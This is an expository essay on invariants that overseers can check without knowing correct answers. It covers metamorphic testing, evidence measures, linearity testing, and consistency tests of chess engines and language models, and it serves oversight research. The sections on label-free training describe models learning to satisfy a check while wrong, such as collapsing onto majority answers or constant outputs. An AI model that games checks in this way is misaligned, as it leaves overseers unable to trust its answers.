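# Kinds of invariants humans can state about answers they cannot produce

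## What an invariant is and what an overseer can do with it

An invariant is a condition that every correct answer to a question must satisfy, and that a person can check without knowing the correct answer. Invariants are useful to an overseer, a person or weaker computer system that has to judge answers it could not have produced. A club player reviewing a chess engine's evaluations is in that position, as is anyone reading a forecast about an event some years away.

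Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Nobody could say then whether 50% was right. But a team that goes out in the group stage, the first round, cannot win the title, so the chance of winning cannot exceed the chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster gave Argentina a 40% chance of surviving it, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, and anyone could see that without knowing anything about the team. The example comes from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, who wanted a way to test AI systems that are better at a task than the people testing them.

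Argentina lost the final 1-0 to Spain in extra time, according to PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). It got out of its group but did not win the title, which fits the invariant. An early exit or a title would also have fitted, because the invariant excludes only a champion that failed to get out of its group.

Fluri and colleagues put the idea in a general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ their correct answers, which exist although nobody knows them. The overseer needs two relations that are easy to check: P, which concerns the questions, and Q, which concerns the answers. The invariant is the claim that

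P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

In the World Cup case, P is "the first event cannot happen without the second" and Q is "the first number is no larger than the second". To apply the invariant, the overseer picks questions x₁, …, xₙ for which P holds, gives them to the system f, and checks whether Q holds for the replies f(x₁), …, f(xₙ).

A violation of Q means that at least one reply is wrong. If every reply were correct, the replies would be the yᵢ themselves, and Q would hold of them. The violation doesn't show which reply is wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% and 40% could be overrating Argentina's chance of the title, underrating its chance in the group, or both.

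Some invariants concern a single question. A person who cannot solve a large system of equations can still substitute a proposed solution and check whether the two sides of each equation are equal. Q must then refer to both the question and the answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, allows for this by using one joint relation over inputs and outputs, but it requires at least two inputs.

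### Why a pass proves much less

Correct answers satisfy Q, as argued above, but incorrect answers can satisfy it too. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 2% chance of winning the title and a 3% chance of surviving the group stage would pass, although 3% is absurdly low for the reigning champions. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would pass half the time.

An overseer catches a wrong answer only if the error breaks the relation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, discuss a program that finds the shortest path between two points of a network without one-way links. The distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. They expected this to expose a certain bookkeeping fault because the program would "most likely" make a different mistake on the way back. The test relies on this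 assumption, since a program that returns the same wrong distance in both directions will pass.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, incidentally measured how inaccurate labels can be while still satisfying an invariant. They showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The invariant was that "A rather than B" and "B rather than A" cannot both be true. The human labels always satisfied it, and they were right on 60% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

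An overseer without an answer key can establish at most that the experts' answers are *logically consistent*. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) states that no procedure of this kind proves the experts' decisions correct. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, however. Suppose two experts answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and differ on 40 of them. Exactly one expert is right on each of those 40, so together they have at most 160 correct answers out of 200, and they cannot both be more than 80% accurate. If they had agreed on all 100, any accuracy from 0 to 100% would remain possible. The paper develops a logic for excluding scores in this way, which applies only to questions with a finite list of possible answers.

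### Hard and soft invariants, and how a check goes wrong

A hard invariant, such as the World Cup inequality, holds without exception, so every violation proves an error somewhere. A soft invariant holds usually or approximately, so a violation is evidence of an error but not proof. For instance, a chess engine's estimate of a position should stay about the same after the engine plays the move it rates best, because the estimate already assumed best play. Some drift is normal as the game goes on and less remains uncertain. Fluri and colleagues put the normal drift at around 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left, and did not count discrepancies that small as violations.

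They kept mostly to hard invariants. This makes the checks sound, meaning that each violation is a real fault, but less complete, since softer rules would catch more faults. They thought this incompleteness would become a bigger problem as models improve and errors get rarer, and that overseers may then have to accept looser rules and vet the violations afterwards.

Any fallible check can mislead in two ways, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the miss and the false alarm. A miss, or false pass, is a wrong answer that satisfies the invariant, like the 3% above. A false alarm is a correct answer that the check rejects. Suppose an overseer turns a chessboard by 90 degrees and expects the engine's evaluation to stay the same, but forgets that there are pawns on the board. Pawns move in only one direction, so turning the board changes the position, and both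 of the engine's evaluations may be correct. The invariant for boards without pawns is still hard, but the overseer applied it where P did not hold. "An error somewhere" therefore has to include errors by the overseer.

Invariants about ordinary language often produce false alarms. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) describes about 560,000 tests that his group ran on three language models, using rules such as that a paraphrase should not change the answer. The group examined 937 violations by hand and judged about 62% of them to be real faults. The rest were false alarms, often because the rewording had changed the meaning or because two different outputs were both acceptable.

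A degenerate solution is an uninformative output that satisfies an invariant perfectly. For example, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question never violates the World Cup rule or the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add to one.

### Testing answers and training on them

An engineer can also use an invariant in place of labels to train the system, before the overseer has any answers to check. Ordinary supervised training adjusts a network until its outputs come close to the labels, which are the correct answers to the training examples. Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, trained a network without labels by penalising it for breaking a known constraint, such as the equation of motion for a falling object.

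Degenerate solutions are a bigger problem when training on an invariant than when testing with one. A forecaster under test has little reason to answer 50% to everything, but training pushes a network towards the easiest way to satisfy the penalty, which is often a constant output. Stewart and Ermon found that one of their networks always learned to give a constant output unless they added terms that rewarded varied outputs.

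Wen and colleagues took the approach to large language models. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, lets a model label a set of claims D as true or false and scores the labelling as a whole:

U(D) = α·𝒫(D) − ℐ(D).

Here 𝒫 measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others, ℐ counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between them. On its own, 𝒫 has a degenerate solution in which every label is the same, since each label is then very easy to infer. ℐ is included to rule this out. For mathematics problems, the rule was that two different answers cannot both be true. As worded, this excludes labelling every answer "true" but still allows labelling every answer "false", so something else must have prevented that, perhaps the few randomly labelled examples that the search starts from.

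The results were good enough that the team at first suspected a leak of the real labels. They then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built from such labels. On average it matched a counterpart trained on production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. In a test designed to make it fail, the method did no better than guessing on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was simply the one that mentioned the sun. Coherence can pick out a concept the model already has, but it can't identify which concept the overseer had in mind.

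The simplest invariant to train on is that the same question has the same answer every time. Several methods sample a group of answers to a problem and reward those that agree with the majority. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports early gains comparable to training on known answers, but the models later optimised agreement at the expense of correctness, with a risk of eventual collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) attributes the problem to the reward, which favours answers the model is already likely to give, so training drives it onto its initial majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more optimistic. It tries to explain when majority votes can replace verification by looking at whole batches of problems, where wrong votes need not all push the model in the same direction. But it too describes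 when label-free training works as an open question.

Once a system has learned to satisfy an invariant, a pass gives the overseer less evidence that the system's answers are right, because the system may now pass even when they are wrong.

### History

Software testers ran into this problem first. Many programs have no practical test oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Chen and colleagues cite Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) for this point. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proposed program checkers, separate programs that verify another program's output. Chen and colleagues observe that any output a checker rejects is wrong, but an output it accepts may still be wrong.

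Their own proposal, metamorphic testing, uses the accepted outputs to create further tests. One of their examples is a search program that wrongly skips an element whenever it moves to the right half of a list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and asked for 25, it correctly returns position 6. A tester would normally stop there. In metamorphic testing, the tester also searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which should be at positions 5 and 7, and the faulty program finds neither. Testers now use "metamorphic relation" for an invariant that links the outputs for two or more related inputs. Terragni counts over 5,450 entries in Google Scholar that mention the technique, and lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used it.

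Stewart and Ermon's work then brought constraints of this sort into the training of neural networks. Fluri and colleagues describe their 2023 checks as a form of metamorphic testing. Earlier work mostly dealt with correct answers that were hard to get, while Fluri and colleagues wanted cases where the answer lies beyond human knowledge. In 2023 they could find few such cases outside games, so besides chess they tested forecasts and legal decisions, where people cannot readily say what the right answer is even if the machine is no better than they are.

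### The kinds of invariant

One way to sort invariants is by what the overseer compares: several answers with one another, one answer with known facts of its field, or an answer with its own question. The source of the guarantee also matters because it largely determines whether the invariant is hard. Invariants that follow from logic or the rules of a game have no exceptions. Those based on an empirical law hold within the range where people have tested it, and those based on the meaning of words cause most of the false alarms.

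| What the overseer compares | Kind | Example | Where the guarantee comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with one another | Symmetry | A chess position has the same value for the player to move after White and Black swap places | Rules of the game |
| | Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question about banana exports get the same forecast | Meaning of words |
| | Negation | The chance that women will hold over half the US Senate in 2035 and the chance that they will not add to one | Logic, provided the wordings are exact opposites |
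| | Order | The men's 100 m world record cannot get slower over the years | Meaning of the word "record" |
| | Probability | Winning the World Cup is no likelier than surviving the group stage | Logic, with the tournament's rules |
| One answer with known facts of its field | Dimensions | A formula for a distance must come out in units of length | Meaning of the quantities |
| | Limiting cases | A formula for how far a ball flies over level ground gives zero when nobody throws it | Logic, or a law already established for the simpler case |
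| | Conservation | The total energy of an isolated system is the same before and after a collision | Empirical law |
| An answer with its own question | Round trip | Proposed factors multiply back to the original number | Logic |

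## How to measure what an invariant says about correctness

A pass is evidence that an answer is correct only if correct answers pass more often than wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

LR = P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong),

where P(pass | wrong) is the chance that an answer passes, given that it is wrong. To update on a pass, the overseer takes the odds that the answer is correct and multiplies them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds.

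Suppose an overseer thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and 98% of correct answers pass a certain check. The other 2% are false alarms. If 60% of wrong answers also pass, the ratio of the two pass rates is 0.98/0.60, or 1.63. A pass then provides 0.7 bits of evidence and raises the overseer's belief that the answer is right from 50% to 62%. If only 5% of wrong answers pass, the ratio is 19.6, and a pass provides 4.3 bits and raises the belief to 95%.

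A failure updates the belief in the same way, using the chances of failing instead of passing. With the weaker check, 2% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones fail, so a failure lowers the belief that the answer is correct from 50% to 4.8%. With the stronger check, the figures are 2% and 95%, and the belief falls to 2.1%. A failure is therefore strong evidence that the answer is wrong with either check, although the weaker check catches fewer wrong answers. This evidence weakens quickly as false alarms increase. If 20% of correct answers failed the weaker check instead of 2%, a failure would still leave a 33% chance that the answer was correct.

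The starting belief matters as much as the ratio. On hard questions the system may be wrong most of the time. If only one answer in ten is correct, a pass on the stronger check raises the overseer's confidence in the answer to 69%, not 95%.

If an invariant is hard and the overseer applies it correctly, every correct answer passes, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1 / P(pass | wrong). The invariant's power is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A pass is worth one bit of evidence at a power of 50% and ten bits at about 99.9%. Bits from several checks add up only if wrong answers pass each check independently of the others.

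### The same invariant against different errors

An invariant's power depends on which wrong answers the system actually gives, because those determine P(pass | wrong). Two numbers picked at random satisfy the World Cup inequality half the time, so a pass from a forecaster who guesses at random gives one bit of evidence for correctness. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always passes, so a pass gives no evidence.

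*Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2026) gives a small program with a bug that one invariant catches and another misses. The program should return the difference between two numbers x and y, ignoring the sign. If x is larger, it correctly returns x − y, but otherwise it mistakenly adds 1 and returns y − x + 1. One invariant is that swapping the numbers doesn't change the answer. This catches the bug, because the program returns 5 for 2 and 6 but 4 for 6 and 2. Another invariant is that adding the same amount to both numbers doesn't change the answer. This never catches the bug, because the addition doesn't affect which number is larger, so the program is either right both times or off by 1 both times.

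Swapping is not always the better invariant. Suppose a different program has the subtraction right but treats every number above 100 as 100. Swapping the numbers never exposes this fault, but adding 20 to both 90 and 95 does, because the answer drops from 5 to 0.

In the first program, swapping works because the two runs go through different lines of code, only one of which is faulty. Ba and colleagues turned this into a measure that counts the code executed in one run of a pair but not in the other. They examined 64 bugs that five metamorphic testing methods had found in database engines, compilers and constraint solvers, and for 50 of them the lines that fixed the bug overlapped with the lines their measure counted. But they also describe a one-line program where the measure is zero and an invariant still exposes a bug. The measure also applies only to programs whose faults sit in particular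 lines. A neural network typically runs the same code whatever the question, so the measure would probably be of little use for one.

The usual way to estimate power is to plant errors and count how many the invariant catches. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (Srinivasan and Kanewala, 2021) applies this method to three programs that have no practical test oracle. BBMap matches short reads of DNA or RNA to a reference genome, IBk classifies data points by their nearest neighbours, and LingPipe picks out biomedical terms in articles. Automated tools made faulty copies of each program, each with one small change to the code. The team discarded copies whose output on the test inputs matched the original's, which left about 200 for each program. They then recorded which of these each relation caught. The last column below converts their figures into bits,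 assuming that a correct program always passes and that a wrong one is equally likely to have any of the planted faults.

| Program | Relations tested | Faults caught by the best relation | Faults caught by the worst | Bits from a pass, best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBMap | 8 | 60% | 3% | 1.3 and 0.04 |
| IBk | 11 | 34% | 8% | 0.6 and 0.1 |
| LingPipe | 10 | 86% | 58% | 2.8 and 1.3 |

All eight BBMap relations are reasonable to expect of a DNA-read aligner, but the best caught twenty times as many faults as the worst, which raises the reads' quality scores. The second best, which replaces each read with its reverse complement (the matching sequence on the opposite strand), caught 36%. Even the best relation in the table gives less than three bits of evidence, which would raise an overseer's confidence that an answer is correct from 50% to about 88%.

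These figures hold for the kinds of faults the tools planted and may not hold for others. An overseer who estimates P(pass | wrong) for an AI system from easier questions with known answers has the same problem, since the system may make different mistakes on the hard ones. For forecasts, the overseer can at least wait for the events and see whether the forecasters who pass are the accurate ones.

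The estimate also goes out of date if an engineer later trains the system on the invariant. If training raised the share of wrong answers that pass from 5% to 60%, a pass would provide 0.7 bits of evidence that the answer is correct, down from 4.3.

### Pruning and characterising

Some invariants only prune, meaning they rule out some wrong answers but not all. A characterising set is a set of invariants that only the correct answer satisfies.

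Take functions on the whole numbers and the invariant

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Setting x and y to 1 gives f(2) = 2f(1), adding another 1 gives f(3) = 3f(1), and so on, so f(x) must be c·x for some constant c. Every such linear function satisfies the rule. The invariant therefore rejects x² and x + 1 but accepts both 2x and 7x. Adding the invariant f(1) = 1 fixes c and leaves only f(x) = x. On its own, f(1) = 1 is very weak, since x² also satisfies it, but the two invariants together are a characterising set.

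That argument needs the invariant to hold for every x and y, and an overseer can only try some of them. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld worked out what a limited number of trials can show in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993). Their setting is a finite set of numbers where addition wraps round, like the hours on a clock. The test goes as follows:

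1. Pick two inputs u and v at random.
2. Run the program on u, on v and on u + v.
3. Reject if f(u) + f(v) differs from f(u + v).
4. Repeat with fresh random pairs and note the share rejected.

Let d be the smallest share of inputs at which f must change to become linear. In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues give the 1993 result that the test rejects at least 2d/9 of all pairs, so d is at most 4.5 times the rejection rate. If 1% of pairs fail, some linear function agrees with f on at least 95.5% of inputs.

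Later work raised the bound to 3d − 6d², which is better when d is small. Each of u, v and u + v is a random input, so each has probability d of being one where f differs from the linear function. For small d, the rejection rate is therefore close to 3d. For a function that is 10% away from linear, the old bound guarantees that at least 2.2% of pairs fail, and the new one guarantees at least 24%. The new bound falls to zero as d approaches one half, but Bellare and colleagues also report that any function at least 25% away from linear fails at least two pairs in nine. That figure can't be improved in general, because the mathematician Don Coppersmith found an example that attains it.

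Together these results mean that any function at least 10% away from linear fails on at least two-ninths of pairs. The chance that it passes on 30 random pairs is then at most (7/9)³⁰, or about one in 1,900. Thirty passes provide nearly 11 bits of evidence against the function being that far from linear, and the overseer doesn't need to know any correct value of f.

The overseer has learned that f is close to some linear function, which may be the wrong one. A program that returns 0 for every input is another degenerate solution, and it always passes. Checking that f(1) = 1 excludes this program, but checking only one value is fragile. A program could return 1 for the input 1 and 0 for everything else, and it would fail the linearity test only on the few pairs that involve the input 1.

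Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how the 1993 paper avoids this problem. The tester picks a random input z and checks that f(z + 1) = f(z) + 1. This neighbour test serves the same purpose as checking f(1) = 1, but at random points across the range. It would not be enough alone either. A function that equals z on the lower half of the range and z + 5 on the upper half is wrong on half its inputs, but fails the neighbour test only at the two places where the halves meet. The linearity test easily detects this function.

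The paper gives exact thresholds for testing a program that multiplies two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by a third. The tester rejects the program if more than 1 in 144 linearity trials or more than 1 in 4 neighbour trials fail. If the program is wrong on at least 1/16 of inputs, the tester rejects it with whatever probability was chosen in advance. For a 99% chance of rejection, the paper's formulas give about 6,900 linearity trials and 190 neighbour trials.

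Even then, the overseer knows only that the program is right on most inputs, and may care about one in particular. If f is linear, f(x) = f(r) + f(x − r), so the overseer can pick a random r, add the program's outputs for r and x − r, repeat with other values of r, and take the most common sum. Both r and x − r are random inputs, so this works even if the program always gets x wrong. Warmbrand calculates that if a program is wrong on a fifth of inputs, at most two fifths of these sums are wrong, so the majority is right. The method works only for functions with a suitable structure, but it is a rare case where an overseer can also correct the errors that remain after a program passes a test.

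### Hughes's experiment

There is a proof of how well the linearity test detects errors, but most invariants have no such proof. For those, the best available evidence comes from planting errors and checking whether the invariant detects them. John Hughes, who created the testing tool QuickCheck with Koen Claessen, compared several kinds of invariant on the same planted errors. QuickCheck generates random inputs, 100 by default, and checks whether a stated property holds for each.

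*How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) tests properties of a small library for search trees. A search tree stores entries, each with a key and a value, such as a name and a phone number, and keeps smaller keys to the left of larger ones. The library can insert an entry, delete one, find the value for a key, and merge two trees into their union. Hughes made eight faulty versions of the library, three with a bug in insertion, two in deletion and three in union, and ran every property against each one.

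| Kind of property | Example | Bugs missed, of 8 | Mean tests to expose a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed output | The keys in the returned tree are in order | 5 | not reported |
| Postcondition | After an insertion, the new key has its new value and every other key is as before | 0 | 77 |
| Metamorphic | Inserting two entries with different keys gives the same contents in either order | 0 | 56 |
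| Model-based | The tree's contents match a plain sorted list after the same operation | 0 | 5.8 |

A zero in the third column means that each bug made at least one property of that kind fail, but not necessarily all of them. The means exclude one of the eight bugs, which makes insertion create duplicate entries. QuickCheck built its random trees by inserting entries, so this bug corrupted the test inputs and made properties of deletion and union fail even though those operations were correct. Hughes calls these failures false positives. The pawns caused the same kind of false alarm in the chess example.

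Checks on the form of the output missed many bugs because a tree can be correctly ordered and still have the wrong contents. For example, one faulty insertion discards the existing tree and returns a new one with a single entry. Hughes points out that all of these checks would pass even if every operation returned an empty tree. The checks caught only the bugs that put keys in the wrong order or duplicated them.

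One bug in union took about 50 tests to expose with a postcondition and 8.4 with a model-based property, although the two properties are logically equivalent. The gap comes from how much of the result each test checks. Both properties compute the union of two random trees, but the postcondition checks the value of only one random key, while the model-based property compares every key and value with the list. If the bug corrupts one entry among many, the postcondition will usually check a different key and miss it. About 80% of the keys that Hughes's generator picked at random weren't in the tree.

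If each test has a 1 in 50 chance of exposing the bug, 100 passes in a row provide about 3 bits of evidence that the bug is absent. If the chance is 1 in 8.4, they provide about 18. So to judge how much evidence a pass provides, the overseer needs to know not only what the invariant implies in principle, but also how much of the answer each test covers and how often the test inputs reach the places where errors occur.

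Careless exclusions also reduce a property's power to detect bugs. Hughes first wrote the metamorphic property for insertion without requiring the keys to differ. It raised a false alarm, because when two entries share a key, the later one should replace the earlier. When he changed the property to skip such cases, it caught one of the eight bugs. A version that instead specified the correct result for equal keys caught three, including bugs that showed up in the cases the other version skipped.

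The model-based figure is less relevant to an overseer than to a programmer, because the sorted list is a second, simpler way of getting the right answer. Someone who can't produce the answer usually has nothing like it and must choose between postconditions and metamorphic properties, both of which took around ten times as many tests as model-based properties. Metamorphic properties also varied the most. The easiest exposed its bug after 2.4 tests on average, and the hardest took 714. Hughes recommends them when a model would be hard to build, though they require writing many more properties. These results come from eight bugs that one person planted in one small library, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact ratios.

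A few metamorphic properties can still be enough to specify an operation completely. For union, Hughes gives two, an idea he credits to Claessen:

- The union of an empty tree with a tree t is t.
- Inserting an entry into a tree and then taking the union with t gives the same contents as taking the union with t and then inserting the entry.

Suppose the first tree has three entries. It is a two-entry tree with one more entry inserted, so the second property gives its union with t in terms of a smaller union. Applying the property twice more leaves the union of an empty tree with t, which the first property gives. The same steps work for a tree of any size, so the two properties together determine the contents of any union, although neither specifies them directly or is sufficient alone.

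The argument assumes that insertion works and that insertions alone can build every tree. Hughes tests the second assumption separately, because deletion or union might produce a tree shape that insertion never does. As with linearity, the properties specify union only if they hold for all trees, but a tester tries only a sample.

### Measuring an invariant by how much it helps a learner

The measures so far concern a finished answer or program. Machine learning researchers have also asked how much knowing an invariant reduces the number of examples a learner needs.

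Yaser Abu-Mostafa studied this in *Hints and the VC Dimension* (1993). He uses "hint" to mean anything known about the function to be learned, such as a symmetry, other than examples of it. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label yes or no in every possible way. The larger it is, the more examples a learner generally needs before its success on them is good evidence of how it will do on new cases.

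For instance, suppose the functions are straight lines in a plane that separate "yes" points from "no" points. For three points that form a triangle, some line produces each of the eight possible labellings. No set of four points has a line for every labelling, so the VC dimension is 3. If a hint requires points on exactly opposite sides of the origin to have opposite labels, only lines through the origin satisfy it, and their VC dimension is 2. Abu-Mostafa analysed how a hint changes the VC dimension of the learning problem, and defined a VC dimension for the hint itself to estimate how many examples a learner needs to learn the hint.

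The VC dimension is a worst-case measure. It depends on which functions remain possible, not on how likely each one is. A hint could therefore remove every mistake a particular system tends to make and still leave the VC dimension unchanged.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision*, wanted a number that would compare very different kinds of help, including rules about the answer, incomplete labels, labels with errors and data from a neighbouring field. Their measure is called PABI. It comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds a learner's error on new cases. The bound is tighter when the learner's starting beliefs, or prior, already put more weight on the right function. In its practical form the measure is

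S = √(1 − H / ln N).

Here N is the number of functions that were possible at the start, all equally likely, and H is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the learner takes the help into account. S is 0 if the help changes nothing and 1 if it leaves only one function. A rule that cuts a million functions to a thousand removes half of the uncertainty on this logarithmic scale and scores 0.71. A set of labels with a quarter missing scores 0.87.

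Entropy also gives a fair way to value a check before anyone runs it. In the example that opened this section, the overseer starts out 50% confident that the answer is correct, which is one bit of uncertainty. Averaged over passes and failures, the check that lets 60% of wrong answers through removes 0.19 of that bit, and the one that lets 5% through removes 0.79.

He and colleagues tested whether their measure predicts how much a learner gains. The main task was to find names in text and classify what each one refers to. With a small set of correct labels plus unlabelled text, the learner scored 38 on F1, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 100. With a large set of correct labels as well, it scored 61. They asked how much of this gap each kind of help would close. The correlation between the measure and the actual gain was 0.92 across incomplete labels, wrong labels, labels from a related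 task and two mixtures. For data from other fields, in this task and in question answering, it was between 0.96 and 1.00.

The 0.92 is good evidence that one number can rank different kinds of help. The higher figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because there were only three outside datasets for names and five for question answering, and a measure that ranked three datasets at random would get the order right one time in six. The team say they kept the square root in the formula partly because it improved the correlation, although it can't affect the ranking. In one case a score of 0.90 went with a gain of only 0.70 of the gap, which they attribute to 88% of the words having the same label.

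There is less evidence on invariants in particular. They tested only one, a rule of the labelling scheme that a word marked as continuing a name must follow another word of the same kind of name, and they tested it only in combination with incomplete labels. The measure also averages over every hypothesis a learner might arrive at, so an engineer can use it to choose which rule is worth training on, but an overseer with a single answer that has passed still needs to know how often that system's wrong answers pass.

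## Symmetries: changes to the question that must leave the answer alone

A symmetry is a transformation of a question that has a known effect on the correct answer. Sometimes the answer stays the same, as when an overseer turns a chessboard without pawns by 90 degrees. Sometimes it changes in step with the question. If White is half a pawn ahead and the two players swap positions, Black is half a pawn ahead, so an evaluation from White's side must change its sign. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, write the two cases in roughly this form:

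f(gx) = f(x)  and  f(gx) = g′f(x).

Here g transforms the question x, and g′ is the matching transformation of the answer. Mathematicians call the second property equivariance.

### Groups and orbits

If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, the directions of the board don't matter. The overseer can leave the board as it is, turn it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflect it left to right, top to bottom or across either diagonal. These eight transformations form a group, which means that doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the eight, and each can be undone by one of the eight. The orbit of a position is the set of boards the group can produce from it. Most orbits contain eight boards, but if every piece stands on the same long diagonal, reflecting the board across that diagonal changes nothing, and the orbit has only four.

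All the boards in an orbit have the same value, so the symmetry reduces eight unknown numbers to one, but it doesn't help the overseer find that number. An engine that values every position at 0 passes the symmetry check, and so does an engine that only counts the pieces, because the symmetries don't change the count. In general, a wrong evaluation passes whenever the error is the same on all eight boards.

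There is an exception when a transformation leaves the question unchanged but would change the answer. Suppose an atom sits exactly halfway between two identical atoms. Reflecting the arrangement through the middle atom gives the same arrangement but reverses any force on that atom. The force must therefore equal its own reverse, so it is zero.

### What a difference between equivalent answers proves

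Suppose an engine gives the values a and b to two equivalent boards whose true value is v, and let d be the difference between a and b. Going from a to v and then from v to b covers at least the distance from a to b:

|a − v| + |v − b| ≥ |a − b| = d.

If the two values differ by d, their errors add up to at least d, so at least one error is d/2 or more. On a scale where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss, an engine that gives a board +0.6 and its rotated version −0.2 is wrong by at least 0.4 on one of them. For a whole orbit, the overseer can take d to be the difference between the highest and lowest of the eight values. The difference doesn't set an upper limit on the errors, since both values could be much further from the truth.

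Elesedy and Zaidi proved a related result about average errors. A model's mean squared error is the spread of its answers within each orbit plus the squared error of the orbit's average answer. Suppose the true value is 0.8, and the engine gives 0.3 to four of the boards and 0.7 to the other four. The mean squared error is 0.13. The average answer is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.09, and the other 0.04 is the spread. The overseer can calculate the 0.04 but not the 0.09.

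Using the model's average answer for all eight boards removes the error due to the spread among its answers and leaves the rest of the error. So if every board in the orbit is equally likely to come up, averaging over the orbit can't increase the mean squared error, however bad the model is.

### Tests of chess engines

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. Leela evaluates a position by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and they let it search 400 nodes, or positions, per evaluation. They ran four checks:

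- For board transformations, they generated positions with no pawns and the same four pieces on each side, applied seven board symmetries and recorded the largest difference in evaluation.
- For position mirroring, they gave White's setup to Black and Black's to White. This works for any position, including those with pawns.
- For forced moves, they compared the evaluation before and after a move that was the only legal one.
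- For recommended moves, they did the same with the move that Leela rated best.

The last two checks compare a position with the one that follows it, so they are not symmetries in the same sense, but they also require two values to be equal or nearly equal. Every check except the first used positions from master-level games. The table gives the share of positions where the evaluations differed by more than each threshold, on the scale from −1 to 1.

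| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in about 1,200 positions under board transformations and about 40 under mirroring. By the d/2 bound, at least one evaluation in each case was off by more than 0.125. Some errors were much larger. In one example, Leela recommended a move for Black in a position from a master game, then lowered its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0% once Black had played it.

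The table doesn't rank the checks by power. The first check had seven chances per position to find a difference and used artificial positions that rarely occur in master games, while mirroring had one chance per position and used ordinary positions. Leela's network also receives each board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image are nearly the same input. This probably explains much of the low failure rate for mirroring.

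More search made Leela more consistent on recommended moves, but slowly. When Leela searched a single node, 11.2% of the evaluations differed by more than 0.25, compared with 0.2% at 400 nodes. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold, or about 1.4 to 1.9 per doubling.

They also tried to find failures more efficiently than by random sampling. A genetic algorithm started from 1,000 random positions, kept those whose evaluation changed most under a 180-degree rotation, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process. Its largest advantage was for differences above 0.75, where it found nine times as many failures as random sampling. That figure is rough because it compares only about 45 failures with 5 (0.09% and 0.01% of 50,000 positions). For differences above 0.05, the algorithm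 found fewer failures than random sampling. It concentrated on severe errors, which an overseer most needs to find.

Stockfish, another superhuman engine, had similar failures. Fluri and colleagues tested one version that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses rules written by chess experts, adjusting both to play about as well as Leela. The rule-based version needed about 50 times as much search to reach that level and was more consistent, but it lost this advantage when given the same amount of search as the other version. The researchers took this as slight evidence that the extra search mattered more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation did.

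*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two other studies of Stockfish with similar results. Méndez and colleagues tested over 40,000 positions and found deviations from every symmetry and other relation they tried. Martin and colleagues reproduced this with a search ten half-moves deep, but found far fewer deviations with deeper searches and positions from real games. For each position, the differences vanished beyond some depth. Beyond that depth, the overseer can't tell whether the engine has found the right value or makes the same error on every board.

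Hu and colleagues then ran tests of this kind in late 2025 on six large language models, five of which answered without an extended reasoning step. The models evaluated 500 pawnless positions and their 180-degree rotations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Each model gave a position and its rotation evaluations within 300 centipawns of each other in at most 10.6% of pairs. The models often declared the rotated positions illegal, and in 818 answers they justified this by falsely claiming that one side had more than one king. They seem to have misread the board description, so their failures on this test may reveal little about how well they judge a position they have read correctly.

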